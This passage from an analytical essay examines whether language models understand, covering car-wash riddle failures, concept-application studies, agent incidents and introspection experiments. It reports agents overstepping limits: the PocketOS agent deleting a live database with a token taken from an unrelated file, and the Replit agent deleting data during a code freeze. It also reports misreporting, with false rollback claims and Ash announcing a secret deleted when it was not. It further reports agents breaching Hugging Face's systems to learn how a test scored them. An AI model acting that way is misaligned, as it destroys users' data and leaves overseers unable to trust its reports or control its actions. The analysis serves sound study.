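Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, use the term *salience bias* for the general problem, in which conspicuous details in a request distract a model from what the task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot succeed, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and added numbers that invite calculation. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not supply a plan. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers. These rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept requests that had made a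 strong model fail.

The models often mentioned the problem and then carried on. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the requests. Wu and colleagues retested such cases from four models, either pointing out the problem or asking about the relevant fact by itself. Each model then gave a correct response more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. This is plausible for the cases they retested, since the models had already mentioned the problem in all of them. But Claude Opus 4.6, probably one of the four, worked through 41.1% of the requests without questioning them, and we can't infer from the retest whether it had the relevant knowledge in those cases.

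### Altered riddles and Potemkin understanding

A well-known riddle describes a man who dies in a car crash that also injures his son. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version explicitly identifies the surgeon as the boy's father, which leaves nothing to solve. In 2024, users found that GPT-4o and other models often still answered that the surgeon was the mother.

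In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman tested whether GPT-3.5 could track what people believe. In the original story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would think it contained chocolate.

Models miss the twist in the car wash question, which looks ordinary, and answer the altered riddles as though they had a twist when they don't. In both cases, the answer would fit the usual question of that form. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes another example, in which a man asked ChatGPT how to drink from a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom. ChatGPT suggested it was a novelty cup. When he turned it the right way up on camera, ChatGPT concluded it must be reversible.

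In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested how well models apply concepts they can define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified roughly 28% of examples (reported as 55% on a scale where guessing scores 100%). They also failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% when editing them.

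In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and said so when asked. A student who explained the scheme that well would almost certainly have found a rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a teacher can test a student's grasp of a concept with a few questions because students tend to misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways. If models misunderstand them in other ways, a model can answer all the questions correctly without grasping the concept. That is a good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof of understanding. But it doesn't show that the models lacked the concepts altogether, since they applied them correctly more often than not. GPT-4o, for example, could use the concept of rhyme to judge a line even though it had failed to use it when writing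 one.

### From mistakes to "no understanding"

The sceptic's argument from the car wash can be set out as follows:

1. Anyone who understands what a car wash is for knows that the car has to be there.
2. Anyone who knows this will answer "drive".
3. The model answers "walk".
4. So the model doesn't understand what a car wash is for.

Sceptics often add a further step. The same process produces the model's good advice about cars, so that advice doesn't come from understanding either.

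The second premise is false for people. Nearly everyone knows that a car wash washes cars, yet 28.5% of Wunderlich's respondents chose "walk". Psychologists have studied a similar mistake with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah's ark, so their mistake doesn't show that they lack this knowledge.

Models, too, can perform below their competence, for example when an instruction makes a model answer before it reasons. Mistakes with rhyme may have a similar explanation, since a model processes tokens rather than sounds. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that fail the car wash question are typically small or have their "thinking" setting switched off. This can't fully explain the failures, because Kimi K2 Thinking, a model trained to write out its reasoning, was right in only two of ten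 attempts in Wunderlich's survey.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself almost every time Jo asked how the car would get washed, much as people who answer "Moses" questions wrongly see the mistake as soon as someone points it out. A sceptic could reply that those people are usually in a hurry, whereas the model repeated its mistake 20 times out of 20. A better reason for suspicion is that the model sometimes mentioned that the car might be needed and still recommended walking, which would puzzle us much more in a person than simply not having thought of it.

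One mistake is an even weaker reason to dismiss all the model's advice about cars, because the mistake reflects a particular weakness. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on a wider range of everyday questions with an unstated requirement. When the requirement was that some object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, the models were right 61.5% of the time on average. For other kinds of requirement, such as whether a shop offers the service at all, they averaged between about 82% and 93%.

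Even if the competence defence shows that a model has the relevant knowledge, it doesn't show that the model understands the user's situation. If a man could always explain that he needs to bring his car to the car wash, but regularly walked there without it, we would doubt that he understood the errand. Similarly, a model that has a fact but often fails to use it has less of what Lin calls functional understanding than one that uses it reliably.

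### From right answers to understanding

Inferring understanding from a correct answer is also risky. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to give that answer to questions of this kind. To distinguish the two, we can ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The answer would change to "walk" if it had depended on the car being needed there, but not if the model just tends to answer "drive".

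Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, which differ by only a few words. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the difficulty, because a lamp is easy to carry. They scored each model by its *selectivity*:

S = P(demanding action, when needed) − P(demanding action, when not needed)

The demanding action is the one that the unstated requirement calls for, such as taking the car. A model that always chooses it gets every "needed" question right, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. These are the results for four of the ten models and for the people who checked the questions:

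| | Demanding action when needed | Demanding action when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test, but it took unnecessary precautions in nearly a fifth of its answers to the easier versions. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human participants. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which people largely agreed.

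The pairs also cast doubt on better prompts as a solution. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, 0.04. Jo's four steps were not among these prompts and may work better. But Jo asked only about washing the car, so the perfect scores could partly reflect a general push toward driving. Jo could have checked this by also asking the gift card question.

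Publicity is another reason to distrust right answers. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says people can no longer use the car wash question to test models because "It's been learned." In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an online poll of four newer models, all four answered "drive", including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. In another Opper poll, one answer supported "drive" by mentioning that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test, so that model evidently drew on published discussion of the question. Yet in a third Opper poll, GPT-5.5 still produced an argument for walking. Publicity could explain the other models' right answers but not this wrong one, so the wrong one is more informative.

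Companies have released newer models since, but we will learn very little if they all say "drive" to the original question, so new questions are more useful. In July 2026, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time on 16 new questions in which something had to be at the destination, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. The best current models can therefore handle this kind of question when the wording is new, though not necessarily every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

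### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model that answers "walk" may lack information about where the car needs to be, or it may have that information and not use it. We can't tell which from one wrong answer, but we could from a pattern of answers.

| Test | If the knowledge is missing | If the knowledge is there but unused |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only where the car will be if the user walks to the car wash | Often wrong | Right |
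| After a wrong answer, ask "Are you sure?" | It changes right and wrong answers equally often | It mostly changes wrong answers |
| Leave out the distance, and compare washing the car with buying a gift card | The same answer to both | Different answers |
| Use the same fact in other tasks, such as planning a morning of errands | Mistakes wherever the fact matters | Mistakes mainly where some other detail is conspicuous |

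The third test compares two errands to see whether the model's answers differ between them once the distraction is removed. Increasing the distance alone would prove little, because a model with no knowledge of car washes would still answer "drive" if the car wash were 20 km away.

The evidence so far suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the knowledge but didn't use it. It could explain the problem when asked, and it did much better when it had to state the task first, although the instructions gave it no new facts. The same is probably true of the cases that Wu and colleagues retested. We don't know whether it is true of the cases where a model never mentioned the problem.

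The smaller models that Li and colleagues studied don't fit neatly into either column. The errand shifted their answers by about the same amount at every distance, so something about it affected them, but not enough. If the shift came from information about where the car had to be, these models had the knowledge but gave it too little weight. If it came from an association between "car" and "drive", they lacked that knowledge. The gift card question would also help distinguish these explanations, because it mentions a car wash but doesn't require taking the car.

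Looking inside the models would be a more direct test. Li and colleagues suggest using their pairs of questions for this, and researchers could use much the same method as others used on Othello-GPT. In a model that answers "walk", they would look for an internal state that indicates that the car has to be at the car wash, and then strengthen it. If the model then answered "drive" for washing the car but still answered "walk" for buying a gift card, it already had the knowledge when it first answered "walk".

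## What do AI agents' destructive mistakes show?

A chat assistant that wrongly recommends walking to the car wash wastes a few minutes of its user's time, but a coding agent that overlooks a fact can act on its mistake before anyone reads what it wrote. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database, even though it had a rule never to guess and the documentation for the command it ran was available to it.

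### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine job in the *staging environment*, a separate version of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It then hit a "credential mismatch", meaning some login details didn't match.

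The agent looked for a way around this and found an API token, a sort of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses. He says he didn't know that it also gave full control over everything PocketOS kept with Railway, the company that hosted its data. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, which held the live database.

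Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the latest copy he could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When he asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It wrote that it had not asked him first, read Railway's documentation or checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also quoted its own rules and wrote that it had broken all of them.

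Crane wrote his post before he knew that the data could be recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, and that Crane confirmed this.

### What others could confirm

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, prints the same command as Crane and confirms that it deleted a live volume. Each man has a reason to blame the other's company, but neither disputes what the agent did. They disagree about why so much damage was possible. Crane says that every Railway token has unlimited power, while Abdelwahab says that Railway offered narrower tokens but admits that its website didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Crane also says that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab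 says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters.

The software company ServiceNow later interviewed Crane, who showed its writer the agent's rules and the session log. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* ends by advertising a product for controlling agents, but it is still a useful check on Crane's story.

| Part of the story | Who supports it |
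|---|---|
| The agent found a token and used it to delete a live volume | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| Railway's system deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| The agent had rules against guessing and against destructive commands | Crane; ServiceNow's writer saw the rules |
| The job was routine, and the obstacle was a credential mismatch | Crane; ServiceNow's writer saw the log and tells the same story |
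| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane |
| The agent took the volume to be a staging volume | Only the agent's explanation afterwards |

The last row matters most for deciding what the agent understood, and it has the weakest support.

The agent's claim to have broken every rule also depends on interpretation. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive "git commands" that the user has not requested. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent did not use it to delete the volume. Any sensible employee would see that a ban on erasing old versions of the code also covers erasing the database, but the agent may have interpreted the rule this way only after Crane asked.

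### The code freeze at Replit

A similar case had occurred nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces a press report that he had worked with the agent for nine days on a database of business contacts and then told it to "freeze" the code. The agent deleted the database anyway. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and promised an investigation.

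Hackaday reports that the agent had run a command that pushes changes to a database. In one message Hackaday quotes, the agent described the deletion as an event rather than its own act, telling Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that something must have happened since he last logged in. In another, it admitted to violating his instruction to make no more changes without permission.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data with a *rollback*, which returns the system to an earlier state. This was false. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. The Stack notes that Replit's own documentation said rollbacks cover database changes. But SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks, so it is at least as likely that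 the agent didn't know the answer as that it made one up.

### A faulty tool?

One can read both cases as equipment failures, with no more purpose behind them than when a garden hose bursts and floods a cellar. On this reading, the agent at PocketOS produced text that happened to be a valid command, and Railway's system carried it out. A badly written script with the same access token would have deleted the same data.

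The companies' conclusions seem to support this. Masad responded by separating development databases from live ones, and Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours. ServiceNow blames the setup and says that the model didn't fail. But whether the agent acted is a separate question from whether somebody should have made the action impossible. If a nurse injects the wrong drug because the hospital keeps two drugs in identical bottles, the nurse still gave the injection, even though the hospital is at fault.

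Abdelwahab writes that a next-word predictor will do what a next-word predictor does. This is the redescription fallacy again, and it fits poorly with his previous remark that the agent had "decided" that deletion was a reasonable step. What happened at PocketOS supports the previous remark. When its first approach was blocked, the agent found another that nobody had suggested, using a key from an unrelated file. Adapting in this way is the usual evidence of minimal agency, and it distinguishes the agent from a burst hose.

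This is only one run, though, and Ward and colleagues' test for intention would give better evidence. Researchers could repeat the job in a safe copy of the system where the mismatch goes away by itself, and see whether the agent still deletes the volume. The Replit case provides less evidence because we don't know what obstacle, if any, the agent was trying to get past.

### Acting without understanding?

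A second possibility is that the agent was pursuing a goal but didn't understand what it was acting on. Abdelwahab leans toward this view, saying that people know live and test systems mean different things, while an agent may delete a volume without registering that a business depends on it. On this reading, the agent understood "volume" only as something it could delete.

Deleting stored data to fix a login problem may have been less absurd than it looks, though it seems to support him. Some database software sets its password when the storage is first created, so a developer who has lost track of the password on a test database may wipe the storage and start again. If the mismatch at PocketOS was of this kind, the agent chose a crude but familiar fix that would have worked in staging. That would show some understanding of how databases work, though it wouldn't excuse using a key meant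 for something else.

The agent's failure to check is harder to explain away. As far as the agent could have learned from Railway, the deletion was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about a deletion eleven days earlier, a Railway employee quotes the documentation as saying that this request permanently deletes "the volume and all its data". Someone who understood this would normally check that she had the right volume. But people who fully understand that a saw cuts fingers sometimes fail to look where their fingers are.

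### Mistaken about one fact?

The agent's explanation suggests a third reading, in which it understood both the job and the rules but had a false belief about which data it was deleting. If so, its action was intentional under the false description "deleting a staging volume" and unintentional under the true one, "deleting the live database". The man sawing Smith's plank made the same kind of mistake.

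This reading fits the agent's skill in the rest of the task, and it makes the disaster easier to understand, because the agent would have been trying to do something fairly harmless. But one false belief doesn't explain why the agent deleted a volume when Crane hadn't asked it to delete any. Even if the volume had held only test data, the agent would have been guessing, and using a key that no one had given it for this purpose. Similarly, an employee who shreds the wrong box of papers when nobody asked her to shred anything has made two mistakes.

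A single false belief explains even less of what the Replit agent did. Even if the agent mistook the live database for a practice one, Lemkin had told it to change nothing, so it should have left a practice database alone too. Its false statement about rollback, however, could easily be a simple factual error.

The PocketOS record is evidence for some agency over none, but it doesn't show how much the agent understood. Researchers could test this by replaying the session up to the deletion with a label added that marks the volume as live. If the agent stopped, it understood the difference between live and test data well enough to act on it, and originally hadn't known that the volume was live. If it still deleted the volume, the missing fact was not the problem. Researchers could also leave the label off and ask the agent, just before the deletion, whether the rules allowed the deletion.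 An agent that answered "no" and then deleted the volume would resemble the models that say the car is needed at the car wash but still recommend walking.

### What can a confession prove?

Many people found the agent's confession the most revealing part of the story. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* says the statement reads like a confession, although AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation.

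Anyone with the log could see whether Crane had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, so the confession adds nothing on these points. The statement "I guessed" is different because it is about what led to the command. But the agent might have inferred this as an outsider would, from the lack of any check in the log.

ServiceNow's writer asked Crane whether the confession came from the same session as the deletion or from a new one. In a new session, the model would be explaining another session's actions in the first person. In the same session, it would be continuing the text that contained the command, but it could still be working out a plausible story from that text. It would help to give the log to a different model, tell it that it deleted the database, and ask it why. If that model writes an equally convincing confession, we learn nothing from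 the original confession about the deletion beyond what is already in the log.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Lemkin's question to the Replit agent, quoted by Tom's Hardware, already contained the confession: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" Chat assistants learn from human ratings, and people who have just lost their data are unlikely to give high ratings to an assistant that argues with them. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect a chatbot that had just helped cause a disaster to divide the blame accurately.

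A confession is evidence only to the extent that it would be less likely if it were false. For example, suppose an agent that had guessed would write this apology 95% of the time, and an agent that had not guessed would write it 90% of the time, because the user is angry and an apology seems called for. If we thought beforehand that the two were equally likely, the apology raises the probability that the agent guessed from 50% to only

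0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by falsely accusing agents and counting how many confess.

The Replit agent was an unreliable source about the incident. Lemkin could check its claim about the rollback, and it was wrong. Tom's Hardware reports that he also found lies or half-truths in an apology email the agent wrote at his request.

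The PocketOS confession is poor evidence about whether language models understand anything, though people on both sides have tried to use it. A sceptic may quote "I didn't understand what I was doing" as proof that they understand nothing, but if that were true, the model's report of what it understood would be unreliable. ServiceNow argues instead that the agent understood its rules because it could explain exactly how it had broken them. Yet the same article warns that an agent can explain its behaviour fluently even if the explanation has nothing to do with the real cause.

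The confession does show that the model could apply the rules to this case once it had seen the result. That makes it more plausible that the model could have applied them beforehand, but doesn't prove it, because when it confessed, the agent also knew that the data were live and that its user was upset. Most drivers can likewise explain after a crash what they should have looked at. Experiments on introspection are needed to test whether a model can report anything about its earlier internal states beyond what it can read in the text.

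### Agents that reported success too soon

Newspapers report the disasters but not the thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so researchers have also watched agents over longer periods. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several language agents their own email accounts, memory files and virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail, so the study shows which failures can happen but not how common they are.

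One agent, Ash, had agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. She asked it to delete the email that contained the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash wiped its email setup and announced that the secret was gone. But it had removed only the program on its own machine. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's owner found it. The owner then had to reinstall everything by hand.

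Ash had some idea that the reset was drastic, or at least it used the right word for it. It knew what it was doing under the description "resetting the email setup", but it was wrong under the description "deleting the secret", because the reset didn't delete the secret. Shapira and colleagues compare the case to the frame problem, since Ash failed to realise that its owner would also lose the use of the email program. Crane proposes that destructive operations should require confirmation. Ash did ask for confirmation twice, but it asked someone who had no authority over the account.

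In another test, someone asked Ash to keep updating a file and checking whether it had changed. Ash started two programs that would run forever, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly described the resulting waste and confusion, but it left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version. As with some of the car wash answers, the agent could state the relevant fact but did not use it.

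An agent called Flux made a more basic mistake when it took its own earlier messages in a chat channel for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code in public to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash, who was in the same conversation, correctly explained the mistake but didn't step in. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Both agents ran on Kimi K2.5, so the model was evidently capable of the correct diagnosis, but whether it reached it depended on whether it was in Flux's position or Ash's.

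Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the self-model they would need to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them. That fits Ash and the email, but the agents also erred in the other direction, often asking their owners for detailed instructions even after being told to work independently. An agent that asks for help with routine matters and then wipes an email account for a stranger seems to have trouble telling which situations call for help, rather than simply being overconfident.

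### Running a shop

Running a business is a useful test for an agent because it has to track money and stock for a long time, and someone can check its picture of the business against the accounts. Leib mentions a shop where the company Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna complete control of hiring, stocking and design. The company had earlier built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day.

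In the first results, from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than a human player. But in one of its runs, it believed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, could not restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The complaint made some sense given its belief that the business had closed, but the model kept building on a false belief when it should have gone back to check it.

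In Project Vend, which also began in 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small, real shop in its office. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but for a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The shop did considerably better in a second phase, with newer models and tools that let the agent see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic changed both at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from better information. Either way, the improvement makes the earlier losses look less like a permanent inability to understand business.

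### Good at the task, wrong about the situation

An agent can be mistaken about its situation and still act skilfully, as a locksmith does when she misreads an address and opens the wrong door. The PocketOS agent's skill allowed it to act on its mistake. A less resourceful agent would have stopped at the credential mismatch, because it would not have found the token or known how to use it.

If the agent's job is to keep PocketOS running, then judging the situation is part of the skill, and an engineer who deletes live databases is a bad engineer however neatly she does it. If the job is to get past a login problem, the agent was resourceful, though we don't know whether its fix would have worked. Whether an agent is skilled thus depends on which goal we measure it against, and agents often pursue the narrower one. An agent can pursue a goal skillfully while misjudging the situation. Such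 behavior is good evidence of minimal agency, but it is no evidence that the agent understood what was at stake.

Two incidents from tests in 2026 show why it matters to find out which part went wrong. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted on the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests. If the models believed those systems were part of the test, they made the same kind of mistake that the PocketOS agent may have made, and the people who ran the tests helped cause it.

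The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems are a different case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that their apparent aim was to learn how the test was scoring them. If so, they had some grasp of the situation, since they were responding to the fact that they were being scored. Clearer labels on live systems might have saved PocketOS's database, but they would do little to stop an agent that knows a system is real and has a use for its contents.

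## Can language models tell what they are doing?

The PocketOS agent could have written its confession from the log alone. In this research, a report counts as *introspection* only if it depends on the model's own internal states, and not just on text that anyone could read.

People can ask a language agent several kinds of questions about itself. These test different abilities, so a model could answer one kind well and another badly. For example, after a coding agent has freed some space on a server, its user might ask how sure it is that the backups are intact, whether it tends to delete first and check later, whether it meant to type the command it typed, or whether it thinks she would have approved.

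### How sure should it be?

A weather forecaster is *well calibrated* if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain. A model's confidence in its answers can be well calibrated in the same sense. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

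Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. It gives another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 20 right, so its accuracy is 50% and the gap is 0.2. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the classic 2022 study by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the options were in the right format. It also found that models could learn, with further training, to predict whether they would know an answer. Lindsey (2026) summarises these results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Other researchers trained GPT-3 to express its confidence in words, and its calibration held up moderately well on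 unfamiliar kinds of questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated but that later training made it less so.

A model can be well calibrated without introspection. An examiner who has never met a student can predict that she will find the date of an obscure treaty harder than the capital of France. A model could learn which questions are hard in the same way, and an outside observer who had learned the same thing could predict the model's mistakes equally well.

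A 2026 experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues shows that this explanation is hard to rule out. They gave models texts that contradicted what the models had learned, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. They measured how strongly the learned answer and the answer in the text each figured in a model's internal activity, and sorted the results into three groups. Then they showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for the learned answer and 54% for the answer in the text, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

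Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tried the same task with simple classifiers that received only the network's initial codes for two words, such as "France" and "Rome", without the contradictory text or any later activity in the model. The classifiers scored 50% and 55%, which shows that the task can be done about as well without introspection, perhaps from how common the words are. This doesn't prove that the model used the same clues, because the classifiers had many more training examples than the model did.

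Lindsey mentions another reason for caution, which is that in one Claude model, the mechanism that registers whether a name is familiar appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. People have a similar problem when they recognize a face and feel sure the name will come to them, but it never does. Calibrated confidence is still useful wherever it comes from, because it helps a user decide which answers to check.

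### Does it know its own habits?

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have a habit that the training examples never named. For example, they trained a model on risky decisions, then asked it to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. It answered "Risk-seeking".

Nobody could have inferred this answer from the question, so it must have depended on how training had changed the model's weights. But the model may not have observed anything about itself. Training might have strengthened everything connected with risk, including both a preference for risky lotteries and a tendency to use the word "risk" when describing itself. The preference and the description would then have a common cause, and the description would not be a report of the preference.

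In a later study that Lindsey cites, Atticus Wang and colleagues made a model risk-seeking by adding one learned pattern of activity to it, and the model could still describe this habit. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the self-description comes partly from an introspective mechanism. But the model could also give that description because the added pattern affects its words as well as its choices. One way to test this would be to ask the same model to describe its user's attitude to lotteries. If it also called the user risk-seeking, with no evidence, the pattern would probably just be making it talk about risk.

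An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) is harder to explain this way. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might have to give a lot of weight to ceiling height and very little to rent. The models reported their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and improved when the researchers trained them to report. They could not have guessed random weights from common sense, and a general tendency to talk about ceilings would not have given them the right numbers. However, according to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them.

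A model might also predict its behaviour by simulating it, as a person asked whether they would return a lost wallet might imagine finding one. In a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same information. Siyuan Song and colleagues replied that a model is generally better at predicting models similar to itself, and that it is most similar to itself. They found no further advantage from being the same model.

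There is fairly good evidence that language models know their own habits, but it concerns tendencies rather than particular acts. A person may know that she often interrupts people without noticing that she is doing it now.

### Did it mean to say "bread"?

Anthropic tested whether a model can tell that somebody else chose its words. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes an example with Claude Opus 4.1:

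1. The researchers showed the model a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked what word it thought of.
2. They filled in its reply for it, with the word "bread".
3. They asked whether it had meant to say that. The model apologised and said it was an accident.
4. They ran the same conversation again, but this time added a pattern of activity for "bread" to the model's internal states while it processed the sentence.
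5. They asked the same question. The model now said it had meant to say "bread", and explained that it had been thinking of a short story in which the word came after a line about a crooked painting.

To find the pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. In symbols,

v = a(bread) − mean of a(other words), and then a′ = a + αv

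Here a is the activity at one layer, α sets the strength of the addition, and a′ is the altered activity. The text was identical in both runs, so only the added pattern can explain the different answers. If the model had disowned "bread" just because the word doesn't suit a sentence about a painting, adding the pattern should have made no difference.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and included several controls. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect as adding the matching one, and neither did adding the matching pattern after the reply, when the researchers asked about it. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which made it less likely that the model had simply misread the sentence as containing the word "bread". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models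 showed a smaller one.

The model's explanation was false, since a researcher had inserted the word "bread" into its response. In this run, the model later backed away from its explanation about the short story. Its answer to "did you mean it?" therefore depended on an earlier internal state, but it invented the reason it gave. A user who reads such an answer can't tell which part reflects the internal state and which part is invented.

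### Checking an answer against a plan

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B. They used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". After answering, the model had to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

As a model processes a conversation, it stores the results for each token and reuses them later. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for one prompt with those for the other, without changing the visible text. When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the results for the haggis prompt, the model could wrongly report that someone had written the beginning of its response for it. They produced this mistake in all eight subjects they tried, though the best moment for the swap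 varied.

The researchers could also hide a real insertion from the model. When they began its answer to the general prompt with "Haggis is", the model detected the insertion, but it stopped doing so once they swapped in the results for the haggis prompt. Across five subjects, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four subjects and 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model must have made the comparison when it was about to report.

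G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as the model's intention, but those results also contain information about what the user asked. If a model's record of the conversation includes a request to describe haggis and its answer is about pizza, the mismatch is a good reason to think something went wrong, whether or not the model ever planned to write about haggis. The test shows that the verdict depends on internal states, but not that those states are intentions.

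Other results make it more plausible that a plan existed. When G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open prompt, the trained model's answers mostly covered the same few topics, while the base model's varied much more. When the researchers started the trained model on a different topic, its predictions of the following words became less certain. By contrast, in Shkolnikov's guessing game, models that had supposedly chosen a numbered option in secret had not chosen one.

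Models also respond to their own writing without reporting anything. G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain a model was about each next token, using its *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over all possible tokens, and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of about 0.69. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Web text is harder to predict, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. But when five models read each other's answers to the same questions, each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in small models and in base models. It also seems to involve a different mechanism from the explicit reports, because the part of the activity that tracked surprise did not affect the verdict.

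### Is this practical knowledge?

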